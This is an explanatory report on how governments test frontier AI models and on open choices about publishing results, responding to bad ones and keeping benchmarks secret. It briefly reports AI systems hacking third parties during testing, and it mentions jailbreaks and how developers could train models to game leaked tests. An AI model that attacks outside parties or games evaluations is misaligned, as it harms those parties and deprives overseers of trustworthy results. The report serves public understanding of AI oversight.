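# Open questions in government AI model testing: publishing results, responding to bad ones, and keeping benchmarks secret

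## How governments test AI models, and the three choices left open

Government agencies test AI models by giving them tasks to find out whether the models could do serious harm or help a person do it. The agencies concentrate on frontier models, the most capable at the time, and mostly on dangers that states already treat as security matters, such as cyberattacks and the making of biological or chemical weapons. A test done before the developer releases the model is called a pre-deployment evaluation. The United States and the United Kingdom both set up institutes for this work in 2023. Since November 2024, testers from nine countries and the European Union have also shared a forum, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its guide for evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), describes much of the testing routine.

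Governments differ on three open design questions: who gets to see the results, what a developer must do after a bad one, and how much of the test outsiders may inspect.

### The testers

| Tester | What it tests for | Must developers take part? |
|---|---|---|
| CAISSI (United States) | Cyber, biological and chemical-weapons capabilities; security flaws in foreign models | No |
| NSA-led process (United States) | Advanced cyber capability, against a classified threshold | No |
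| UK AISI (United Kingdom) | Dangerous capabilities, strength of safeguards, loss of human control | No |
| EU AI Office (European Union) | Large-scale ("systemic") risks from the most capable general-purpose models | Yes, under the EU AI Act |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Prohibited content and security risks in AI services open to the public | Yes |

In the European Union and China, developers do much of the compulsory testing, and the authorities check their work or run their own tests.

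The first American body in the table has had three names in three years. It began as the AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency of the Commerce Department. In June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which NIST (2025) presented as a reform under President Trump's direction. It took its current name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after an order of 29 September 2026. MeriTalk's *Trump’s AI Accord Draws Calls for Stronger Agency Resilience* reports that in this order Trump told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official language. The British institute had already replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in February 2025, and the international forum also dropped "safety" from its name. After the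 first American renaming, Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* described the centre's core function as largely the same.

CAISSI is small and has no permanent basis in law. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reported that it was allocated $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, and had no permanent director.

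The NSA-led process is newer and more closed. Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, made the director of the National Security Agency, the American signals-intelligence service, responsible for deciding which models cross the classified threshold. When the White House finished the framework in August, it did not disclose the document, the metrics or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Later that month, the NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were participating (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (Ropes & Gray, 2026) calls the process "voluntary in form" and draws attention to how much machinery the order builds around it.

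### One test, from agreement to decision

Suppose an American developer has finished training a model, and CAISI wants to know how much the model could help a novice with dangerous chemistry.

No law obliges the developer to cooperate, so the centre needs an agreement. By May 2026 it had one with each of the five leading American developers (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI) and had completed more than 40 evaluations. The newest agreements allow testing before and after release. They also let specialists from other agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group on AI and national security, as Edwards (2026) reports in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. A government can test open-weight models without asking, because anyone can download their parameters, but the developer has usually released the model by the time testers get it.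 CAISSI's web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026.

The public version of a model has safeguards, which are the refusals, filters and access limits meant to stop people from using its dangerous capabilities. These interfere with testing, because a model that can explain how to make a nerve agent but refuses to would score the same as one that can't. Developers therefore often give the centre a version with the safeguards reduced or removed, so it can study what Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* called the model's "unmitigated capabilities". Some of this testing takes place in classified environments.

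The testers then choose the tasks. They usually want a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, because it lets them compare models. According to the International Network's guide, evaluators should write down why they are testing and define the capability they want to measure before checking whether a benchmark measures it. They should also watch for "saturated" benchmarks, on which the strongest models all score so high that the score no longer separates them.

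The centre recently developed a chemistry benchmark, DualChem, with the testing company Scale AI. Experts curated its 600 questions, and evaluators with doctoral-level training reviewed them. The questions are deliberately ambiguous, covering topics such as protein synthesis procedures that can be used for good or harm. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, said it was essential to use material no model had seen before. He was worried about contamination, the presence of test tasks or answers in a model's training data. A contaminated model can reproduce an answer it could not have worked out, which raises its score without any gain in ability. Keeping the questions or answers private reduces this risk, and a benchmark kept private in this way is called "held-out".

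Once access and tasks are settled, the testers still have to get the model to do its best, which is called capability elicitation. A clumsy prompt can hide an ability that a determined user would find in an afternoon. Evaluators therefore rewrite prompts, rerun the tasks and look for settings that reduce refusals or misunderstandings. But if they tune their prompts too closely to one set of questions, they will overestimate the model's abilities. The International Network's guide recommends that they record every change, why they made it and how it affected the score, so that others can judge whether the final procedure was a fair test. It also allows prompts to vary between models when the aim is to find the most each model can do, but calls for identical marking.

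A second language model often does the marking, and under the guide, evaluators should compare a sample of its marks with human judgement. The final answer is a poor basis for marking agents, which are systems that carry out a chain of actions. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluation, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books the right flight but makes a serious mistake in the process, which a grader who looks only at the booking would miss.

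Every score also has a margin of error. If the questions are independent of one another, the 95% margin on a proportion *p* from *n* questions is roughly 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a score of 67%, that is about 4 percentage points either way on 600 questions and about 12 on 60. The margin matters when a test has a threshold, the score or finding that is meant to trigger a consequence, because a model that scores two points above the threshold may have a true score below it.

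Testing produces a report, which is in principle followed by a decision, but little written guidance covers that decision. In January 2026 the centre issued a draft of good practice for benchmark tests, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Its three parts cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. The international guide leaves out even the interpretation of results. Fenkell's view was that policy decisions belong to the government. Technical guidance of this sort could not be expected to settle which part of government decides, by what rule, and with what power over the developer.

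### What it means to fail

The word "fail" can be ambiguous in AI testing because a high score is not always good. On a test of dangerous capability, a high score is the adverse result, meaning the one that counts against release. On other government tests, a low score is the bad one. For example, when the American centre examined models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, it concluded that they underperformed in accuracy, security and cost efficiency.

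Cyber capability is even harder to classify as a good or bad result, because a model that finds security holes is as useful to a defender as to an attacker. Under the NSA-led process, crossing the threshold isn't simply a failure, since it makes a model a candidate for early use by trusted partners, partly to strengthen critical infrastructure.

A model may score low on a dangerous-capability test because it lacks the ability, because the testers drew the ability out poorly, or because safeguards that were still on blocked its answers.

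Adverse results can be divided into three kinds. The first is a dangerous capability above a threshold, such as the ability to break into a well-defended network unaided. The second is a failure of safeguards. In DualChem, models that recognised a question as potentially dual-use still answered it in most cases, and their willingness did not depend, as the researchers had expected, on how the risk compared with the benefit. The third is harmful behaviour during the test itself. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each hacked third parties while undergoing testing, which was evidently a problem even without a threshold.

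The remedy depends on what the test found. A developer can often repair a weak safeguard by retraining the model to refuse or by adding a filter, and the testers can then try again. A dangerous capability is much harder to remove, because poisoners and pharmacists use some of the same knowledge. The practical responses are to limit who gets the model, withhold it, or add safeguards strong enough for what it can do. Misbehaviour during a test calls for immediate tighter containment, followed by an investigation into why the model acted as it did.

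DualChem shows how easily one exercise can mix capability and safeguard findings. Scale ran about 30 frontier models on it. They were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached roughly 67%. Those scores measure capability, and a better refusal filter would leave the underlying knowledge unchanged. The tendency to flag a question and answer it anyway is a safeguard finding, and a filter might well fix it. Each kind of finding means little without the other. Poor safeguards do little damage on a model with little capability, while a very capable model needs safeguards that withstand jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent). Capability findings matter more for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads the parameters can train the refusals away.

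The version of the model being tested matters for the same reason. Testers can measure capability on a model with its safeguards removed, but to test the safeguards they need the version that the public will use. The international guide mainly covers capability tests. It leaves tests of safeguards, and of how a model is inclined to behave, to other documents.

### The three choices

An agency that tests an AI model can keep the results to itself or share them with the developer, who is best placed to act on them. It can also share them with other agencies, which may need to defend their own networks. It can give a wider audience a summary that states the conclusion without the numbers, or it can publish everything. The American government crashes cars to test them, analyses the data and shares it with the public. CAISSI, by contrast, has stopped publishing its research, as the Associated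 Press reported in November 2026. It still publishes guidance on method, and later that month it released a draft on measuring how much help a model gives its user, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

A testing scheme could require nothing of a developer after an adverse result, or it could require the developer to fix the model and have it tested again, restrict access to vetted users, delay release until some condition is met, or recall the model. Before release, every option except recall is available. After release, a company that runs the model on its own servers can still withdraw it, but the publisher of an open-weight model cannot get the copies back. Under a voluntary scheme, the developer chooses how to respond unless its agreement provides otherwise. The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and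 Security* explicitly rules out reading its testing provisions as a licensing requirement.

A benchmark has at least four parts that an agency can disclose or withhold separately: the tasks, the method of running and marking them, the threshold, and the scores. Three American programmes differ in which parts they disclose.

| Programme | Tasks | Method | Threshold | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
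| NIST's AI Technology Evaluation | Secret | Metrics published | None announced | Published by named model |
| DualChem | Held out | Described in outline | None announced | Overall figures public |
| NSA-led process | Classified | Undisclosed | Classified | Shared with developers "as appropriate" |

In July, NIST (2026) launched a general testing service, separate from CAISI's national-security work, with three tests and results from a single model. NIST runs submitted models on data that the developers never see, and it plans to publish each model's scores with measures of uncertainty. The service is still small, but it weakens the argument that an agency must hide scores to protect its questions. The case for hiding scores is stronger for classified tests, because an adversary could use a high score alone to choose which model to steal.

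### How the choices pull on one another

Published scores from a secret test have little verifiability, which is the ability of someone other than the tester to check that a reported result is correct. Someone who learns that the best model reached 67% on DualChem cannot see whether the questions were hard, whether the answer key was right, or whether the testers drew out each model's abilities equally well. The problem is worse in the NSA-led process, because the same official sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no outside party with technical expertise can catch errors.

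Making the tasks public would solve that problem, but models could then be trained on them. Taylor, who set up the American centre, wants safety benchmarks that are "public and interpretable". Fenkell wants tests that no model has seen. Both want results that people can trust, but they disagree about whether the greater threat to that trust is a tester whom nobody can check or a model that has already seen the questions.

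The damage from a leak depends on the kind of test. Leaked answers to a dangerous-capability benchmark push the score up, so the model looks more dangerous than it is, which errs towards caution. A leaked safeguard test is worse, because a developer could train its model to refuse those particular requests and little else, which would hide the danger without reducing it. The case for keeping tasks secret is therefore stronger for safeguards than for capabilities, at least where the worry is accidental contamination. A developer that wanted a low capability score could also train its model to do badly on leaked tasks.

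Thresholds and consequences also depend on each other. If crossing a threshold has no consequence, the result only provides information. That information may still be useful, and if the agency publishes it, customers, insurers and legislators may press the developer to act even when no rule requires it to. If only the developer sees the result, any response depends on the developer's conscience. When the threshold is secret but crossing it has real consequences, a company could have its release delayed without knowing how far its model exceeded the threshold or whether the testers had made a mistake. The more an adverse result harms the developer, the stronger the case for letting someone outside the agency check it.

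The evidence on these three choices is uneven. Laws, orders and agreements establish what an agency may do and what a developer owes it, though an agency can leave a power unused for years. The publication record shows which results were released, but only occasionally why others were withheld. Case reports can trace what a company did after a bad result, but there are few of them, and they can't show what would have happened without the test. Experiments can measure how much exposure to a benchmark inflates scores, generally on less dangerous tasks than those used in a classified facility. A working prototype can prove that outsiders could check a secret test, but not that an agency would let them. Formal theory can work out when disclosure helps and when it backfires, under assumptions that may not fit AI. There are decades of experience with testing cars, engines, drugs and face recognition,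 though these products mostly change more slowly than AI models. Proposals from companies, legislators and the public help show which policies might pass, but they are poor evidence of which would work.

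## What the laws, orders and agreements say

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Most of it concerns defending government and private networks against AI-assisted hacking. Only Section 3, about a page long, covers model testing. It gave three departments 60 days to build a classified process for measuring cyber capability and a voluntary framework through which developers could offer their models. The three are the Treasury, the Department of War (acting through the NSA) and Homeland Security (acting through CISA, its cybersecurity agency). They had to consult the Commerce Department through the director of NIST, but the order does not mention CAISI.

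### Section 3 of the American order

Clause (a) calls for a "classified benchmarking process" and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The clause does not expressly classify the threshold or the results, although a number that officials work out in a classified process will normally be classified too. The clause also does not define "advanced cyber capabilities". *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, pointed out that the order does not define "covered frontier model" either.

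A developer therefore can't tell from the text whether its next model will qualify. Federal agencies usually invite public comment when they set a standard, which gives companies an early look at the criteria, but Ropes & Gray don't expect that to happen here. Michelle De Mooy, an AI governance consultant, contrasts this with rules based on computing power. The previous federal threshold was 10²⁶ training operations, which a developer can estimate before training starts. De Mooy (2026) concedes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that this is a poor measure of danger, because better algorithms and further training that takes little compute can make a model more capable without pushing it over the threshold. She suggests publishing a rough screen of this kind and keeping the detailed tests secret. American export controls have worked that way for decades. The government published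 the encryption key length that brought a product under control but kept its own assessment methods classified.

The same clause gives the decision to the NSA's director, who must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. But the words "such a determination" follow a phrase about determining the threshold, so on a literal reading the director sets the threshold and no one is assigned to apply it to a given model. Lawyers at Wilson Sonsini take the clause to cover the decision on each model, and the Federation of American Scientists takes it to cover both setting the threshold and applying it. The White House probably intended the broader reading. Even so, the order has no rules for borderline cases on how many times testers must run the benchmark, what margin of error they may accept, or whether they should test the model with its safeguards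 on.

The agencies must share their assessments "with AI developers and researchers as appropriate", which would let the NSA brief an academic who had no connection with the developer. The order doesn't name anyone to decide what is appropriate. It also sets no deadline for telling a developer anything, and Wilson Sonsini warns that this could disrupt release plans. The order neither requires nor forbids publishing the assessments.

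Under the voluntary framework in clause (b), developers "would be able to" ask the government whether a model in development meets the definition, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and work with the government to choose the "trusted partners" who get the model early.

The 30 days come before the developer's planned release to "other trusted partners", which could be companies that run power grids or hospitals. The public might get the model much later. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that gave the government two days would still meet the order's terms. The order requires protection for the developer's secrets during this time, but has no provision for testers who need longer or who find something alarming on the last day. De Mooy adds that nobody outside knows when the 30 days start. She argues that a proper framework would let the developer release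 the model after the period ended unless the government invoked some other legal power and gave its reasons.

An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. Trump rejected it hours before a planned signing ceremony, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. His adviser David Sacks welcomed the shorter period because it would let companies comply without delaying new models. That benefits companies, but a review designed never to delay a release is poorly suited to stopping one. It can still help defenders prepare for the model.

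The framework that the agencies completed in August may fill some of these gaps. The White House had not released it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The White House later withheld key documents from a nonprofit that had sued for them, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

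### No consequence for a bad result

If a model crosses the threshold and the NSA's director designates it, the developer may offer the government access and help to choose trusted partners. The order has no category for a model too dangerous to release, and it doesn't require the developer to repair the model, submit it for a second test, restrict it or hold it back.

The designation does more to spread a model among defenders than to contain it. Section 2(c) of the White House order directs CISA to help agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, get access to covered models "where appropriate". Sharing makes sense for a tool that finds security holes, but it would make little sense for a model that could help someone make a pathogen. The order's benchmark measures only cyber capability, so a model that failed a test of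 biological weapons risk, or attacked a third party during testing, would fall outside Section 3 unless it also scored high on hacking.

A developer that refuses access can still be given the label. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, made this objection on the day of the signing, and Breaking Defense also concluded that developers could not opt out of the NSA's assessments. In practice, the NSA would presumably need the developer's help to test an unreleased model properly, but it could test a released one much as any customer could.

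Clause (c) bars anyone from reading the section as authority for "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The bar applies only to "this section", not to other statutes, and a president can't create a licensing system by executive order unless Congress has already granted the power. Wilson Sonsini identifies two such sources of power. One is the Defense Production Act, which the Biden administration used to demand information from model developers. The other is export control, and a model designated for its hacking ability would be a strong candidate for it. The government used an export-control order that same summer to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days. So a bad result can have serious consequences for an American developer, but under laws unconnected to the threshold.

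Companies may also face informal pressure to join a voluntary scheme. Ropes & Gray expect that if most large developers join, customers and courts may start to treat participation as ordinary care, and a company that stays out will have to explain why. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the September accord between the White House and six companies is also voluntary.

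A developer that thinks the NSA has made a mistake has little recourse. Under Section 5(c), a standard provision in executive orders, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court. Developers keep any rights they have under other laws, but would struggle to use them without seeing the standard or the evidence. De Mooy wants developers to get written reasons and an appeal to a different authority, with redactions only where national security requires them.

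### The argument over secrecy

Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, published one of the fuller critiques, *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026), two weeks after the signing. Her main concern is who learns the results. The companies that take part will presumably find out how their own models score, although their staff without security clearances may not. The public and many of the people who defend American infrastructure won't learn the scores. The order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. Smaller companies, academics and journalists can't find out what the threshold is, how the NSA set it, or whether the agency applies it consistently. Hickok contrasts this with drug approvals,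 vehicle safety and environmental permits, where agencies publish at least some criteria and leave records that a court or an independent expert can later examine.

Hickok also objects to the choice of agency. The NSA is an intelligence service with a culture of secrecy, and under the order it helps decide which outside organisations get the most capable models first. An administration could use that position to favour some companies over others. She also doubts that foreign governments will accept the NSA's judgement on which AI systems they can use. Ropes & Gray similarly point out that foreign developers' own governments may not want them to give a model to the NSA.

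Some of this criticism is about things the order doesn't require, which officials are still free to do. The NSA could send Congress an unclassified summary without breaching the order. Congressional committees also have their own powers over the intelligence agencies, which no executive order can remove. But her point about consistency is hard to answer. If the agency designated one company's model and passed over a rival's with the same score, nobody outside the process would be able to tell.

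The case for classification is strongest for a benchmark's tasks. A cyber benchmark is partly a list of the attacks that the government knows how to recognise, and Hickok accepts that secrecy keeps adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and can't detect. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argues that the framework is more a way to give the government a head start on what new models can do than a safety certificate, and a state would want to keep that knowledge private because it is useful for attack as well as defence. The column also suggests that the secrecy probably hides little, because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe.

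If that is right, it supports keeping the tasks secret, but not the rules. The government could publish how many models it had reviewed, how long the reviews took and how a developer could appeal without revealing any exploits. De Mooy takes roughly this position, and would classify particular technical findings but not the existence, length or outcome of a review. Of these, only publishing the outcome is doubtful, because of the risk of theft. Secrecy also creates a security risk. The Congressional Research Service warns that a government store of sensitive details about every leading model would itself attract attackers.

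### The CAISI agreements

CAISI works under agreements with individual companies. In August 2024, while it was still the AI Safety Institute, it signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the memoranda as not legally binding. They set up a framework for the institute to receive major new models before and after release and to do joint research on measuring and reducing risks. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the two companies.

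In May 2026 the centre added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and renegotiated the older agreements to fit the Commerce secretary's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) quotes a spokesperson calling the revised versions "updated MOUs", so they are evidently still memoranda of understanding. The centre's announced aims were to share information, encourage "voluntary product improvements", and give the government a clear view of AI capabilities and of international competition.

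NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* doesn't mention whether anyone will publish the results or what a company must do after a bad one, though the word "voluntary" suggests the company doesn't have to do anything. The Congressional Research Service found that the 2024 agreements didn't provide for public transparency about testing. Six days after the signing, the link to the May announcement on the Commerce Department's website led to an error message, and later to CAISI's general site, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026).

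An agreement with no penalties can still lead companies to fix flaws. NIST (2025) reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic had each described security improvements they made because of evaluations that CAISI carried out with UK AISI. In both cases the company wanted the flaw fixed. A company might be less willing to act on a finding that threatened the launch of a profitable model, and the announced terms do not cover that situation.

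It is also unclear how these agreements fit with the NSA-led process. When the press first reported that the White House was considering an order, Tom's Hardware expected the two to run in parallel, but the eventual order did not specify how they relate. A developer could in principle submit the same model to both, get a reassuring result from one and a worrying result from the other, and have no rule about which to follow.

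### The European Union

The EU's AI Act gives its testers much more power. It imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models, with heavier ones for models that pose "systemic risk", meaning risk large enough to affect the whole European market. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission must publish a list of these models, the European counterpart of "covered frontier models", subject to the protection of trade secrets.

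Article 55 requires these developers to evaluate their own models, including by adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The Commission's powers come on top of that. They work roughly as a sequence:

- Under Article 91, the Commission can demand a developer's documentation and any further information it needs to check compliance.
- Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself if that information isn't enough, or in order to investigate systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts and demand access through a programming interface or by other means, including source code.
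- Under Article 93, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce a risk, to restrict the model, or to withdraw or recall it.
- Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer that refuses any of this up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Article 93 uses the word "request", but a developer that ignores one can face a very large fine under Article 101. The power to impose fines took effect on 2 August 2026. Developers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

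The Act has no numerical pass mark. The Commission can ask for measures to reduce a risk when an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern", and can restrict or recall a model where that is "necessary and appropriate". This wording lets officials act on a danger that no benchmark was designed to detect, but it also makes it hard for a developer to predict what will happen after a given score. The developer has more protection than it would in the United States. It has a right to be heard before the Commission fines it, it can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding, and it can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

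The Act guarantees the public less information. Article 78 requires the Commission, and everyone else applying the Act, to keep the information they obtain confidential so as to protect trade secrets, source code, inspections and public security. Nothing obliges the AI Office to publish the results of an evaluation. Article 78 doesn't forbid a careful summary, but officials would have to show that it compromised none of these things, and they wouldn't have to justify releasing nothing.

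Most of the detail on reporting is in the Code of Practice of July 2025, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act. Under its safety and security chapter, a signatory writes a framework setting out which risks it will accept, then a report on each model explaining why it stays within those limits. The AI Office must receive the report by the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 working days later if the developer sends an interim version. The AI Office therefore has no equivalent of the American 30 days, and a model may already be on sale when officials first read its report.

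The report must contain at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. This gives officials a limited way to check the developer's marking, since they can read actual answers without rerunning the test. The public gets less. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they first decide what is necessary themselves. They can also remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or expose commercial secrets.

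The code also requires signatories to say in advance what they will do if the risks are unacceptable, which can include withholding or recalling the model. That is closer to a rule about adverse results than anything in the American texts, although each developer sets its own threshold for unacceptable risk. When the code came out, Meta declined to sign it and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. A developer that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's requirements and show by other means that it does.

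Article 92 of the Act requires the Commission to adopt implementing acts on how official evaluations run and how it chooses independent experts. Those details matter for secret benchmarks because the Act itself doesn't settle whether a developer may see the tasks on which its model did badly, or whether it may have its own expert repeat the test. The Act also doesn't oblige the Commission to announce that it has demanded information or opened an evaluation, so outsiders can't infer from the absence of a public case that the Commission hasn't used these powers.

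### China

Unlike the other systems, China's has a published pass mark. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion must complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China. The measures don't cover companies that only develop a model or use it internally.

The technical requirements appeared in February 2024 in a document called TC260-003. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, succeeded it on 1 November 2025 and kept the basic design. The 2024 document set these minimum figures:

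| Test | Question bank | Sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe content | 2,000 questions | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 questions | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 questions | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The content questions cover 31 risks, including incitement against the state, discrimination, and breaches of privacy and commercial secrets. The test in the last row of the table prevents a company from passing with a model that refuses everything. It includes questions on political and cultural subjects, so a service can't pass by refusing every question about China's institutions.

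These tests measure what a service will say, so they are closer to a test of safeguards than of dangerous capability, and a low score is a bad result. That is why China can publish its threshold with little risk, since knowing that 90% of answers must be acceptable doesn't help anyone build a weapon.

The company compiles its own question bank and either runs the assessment itself or hires someone to do it. It submits the results to the provincial branch of the regulator, which can test the service with its own questions before the file goes to the national office. The regulator's check matters because self-testing is easy to game, since a company could keep drawing samples until it got a good one. By the usual formula for sampling error, a service whose true rate of acceptable answers was 89% would still reach 90% in about one in six random samples of 1,000 answers.

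The regulator publishes the names of the services that have completed filing, but not their scores, the test questions, or the names of those that failed. A service that is required to file can't lawfully open to the public until it has done so, so a developer whose service fails has to revise it and try again. After launch, the interim measures require a provider that discovers illegal content to stop it, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report to the authorities. The authorities can suspend the service if the provider refuses to fix the problem.

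The standard is formally a recommendation, as the "T" in its name indicates, but it has force because officials use it to judge filings. They can also ask for more than the published figures, so a company that meets all of them still can't be certain of approval.

### The United Kingdom

UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has no statutory basis. It tests unreleased models because developers let it. It can't demand access, order changes to a model or delay a launch.

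In a February 2024 statement on its approach to evaluations, the institute described itself as a secondary check, not a regulator, and said that its tests are not a government certification that a system is safe. Developers still decide whether to release their systems and are responsible for those decisions. One reason for the institute's caution is that its methods can reveal a danger but can't prove that there is none. The disclaimer also protects the institute from companies that would like to advertise their models as government-approved.

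The institute said it would give its findings to the developer and aim to publish a selection of results, leaving out material that was proprietary, sensitive or related to national security. It would keep the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could manipulate the tests. The institute can revise these intentions without asking Parliament, but they are more definite on publication than Executive Order 14409, which does not commit to publishing any results.

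### The texts compared

| Text | Who sees results | What follows an adverse result | What outsiders can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Developers and researchers "as appropriate"; no provision on the public | No required response; designation opens the way to early access for the government and trusted partners | Nothing guaranteed; the process is classified |
| CAISI agreements, as announced | Shared within government; feedback to developers; no provision on the public | "Voluntary product improvements"; no required response | No provision |
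| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | AI Office; the public gets developers' summaries where necessary; no duty to publish official evaluations | Risk reduction, restriction, withdrawal or recall, with fines for refusal; no fixed score | Some samples go to the AI Office; no provision on public access to official tests |
| China's interim measures and standard | Regulator; the public gets the names of services that passed | No lawful public launch until the service completes filing | Pass marks and risk categories, but not the questions |
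| UK AISI's policy statement | Developer; the public gets a selection | No required response; the developer decides | General approach, but not detailed methods |

Officials won't necessarily do what a law or agreement permits. Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act almost always use the word "may", so the Commission could comply without ever testing a model. In the United States, CAISI published assessments of models and then stopped, without any announced change to the terms of its agreements. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI staff have also been asked to report informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). The article reports that some critics worry the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings, while others think closer ties could bring it more money and influence. The announced agreements don't rule out either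 outcome.

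## What has been published and what has been withheld

In May 2024 UK AISI published one of the first sets of government test results on frontier models. The institute had tested five models that were already on the market, but it withheld their names and referred to them by colours. Simple jailbreaks worked on all five, but a company choosing between the models couldn't tell which results belonged to which. By the end of that year the British and American institutes were naming the models they tested.

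| Report | Model named? | Timing of the report | Tasks and method | Sample size and scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, May 2024 | No; five models under colour names | After release | Outline only; more than 600 private chemistry and biology questions | Scores by colour name |
| UK and US institutes, November 2024 | Yes: upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | After release, on tests done before it | Described; a mix of public and private tasks | Both given |
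| UK and US institutes, December 2024 | Yes: OpenAI's o1 | After release, on tests done before it | Described; a mix of public and private tasks | Both given |
| CAISI, September 2025 | Yes: three DeepSeek models, with four American ones for comparison | After release | 19 benchmarks, some public and some built by CAISI | Both given |
| CAISI, late 2025 | Yes: Kimi K2 Thinking | After release | Benchmarks described | Scores given |
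| UK AISI, April 2026 | Yes: Claude Mythos Preview | During a limited release | Cyber challenges and a simulated network attack | Both given |
| CAISI, May 2026 | Yes: DeepSeek V4 Pro | After release | Benchmarks described | Scores given |
| UK AISI and CAISI, July 2026 | Yes: Kimi K3 | In the month of release | Preliminary assessment of cyber capability | Main finding on safeguards |

The Kimi models come from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company that, like DeepSeek, lets anyone download its models.

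The institutes ran both joint tests of 2024 before release, but published the results about four weeks after Anthropic launched its model and about two weeks after OpenAI launched o1, so outsiders could not have used the reports to object to either launch. Claude Mythos Preview is a partial exception, because UK AISI's report came out before the general public could use the model. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reports that Anthropic had at first given it only to a limited group of organisations to look for security holes.

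Sample sizes make the scores much easier to interpret. In the o1 test, American evaluators used 40 public cyber challenges. The model solved 18 (45%) and the best comparison model solved 14 (35%), a difference of only four tasks. UK AISI gave Claude Mythos Preview ten attempts at a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, and the model completed it three times. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, which a reader couldn't tell from "30%" alone. The result still mattered because no model had completed that attack before.

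Some British findings also reach the public through system cards, which developers publish to describe a new model's tests and risks. In July 2026, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* noted that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for its Mythos and Fable models each listed several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. These findings come out on launch day, but the developer decides how to describe them.

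### More than 40 American evaluations

By 5 May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased, but NIST did not list them in its announcement that day. The table includes five reports published by then that carry CAISI's name, so CAISI had published at most about one evaluation in eight.

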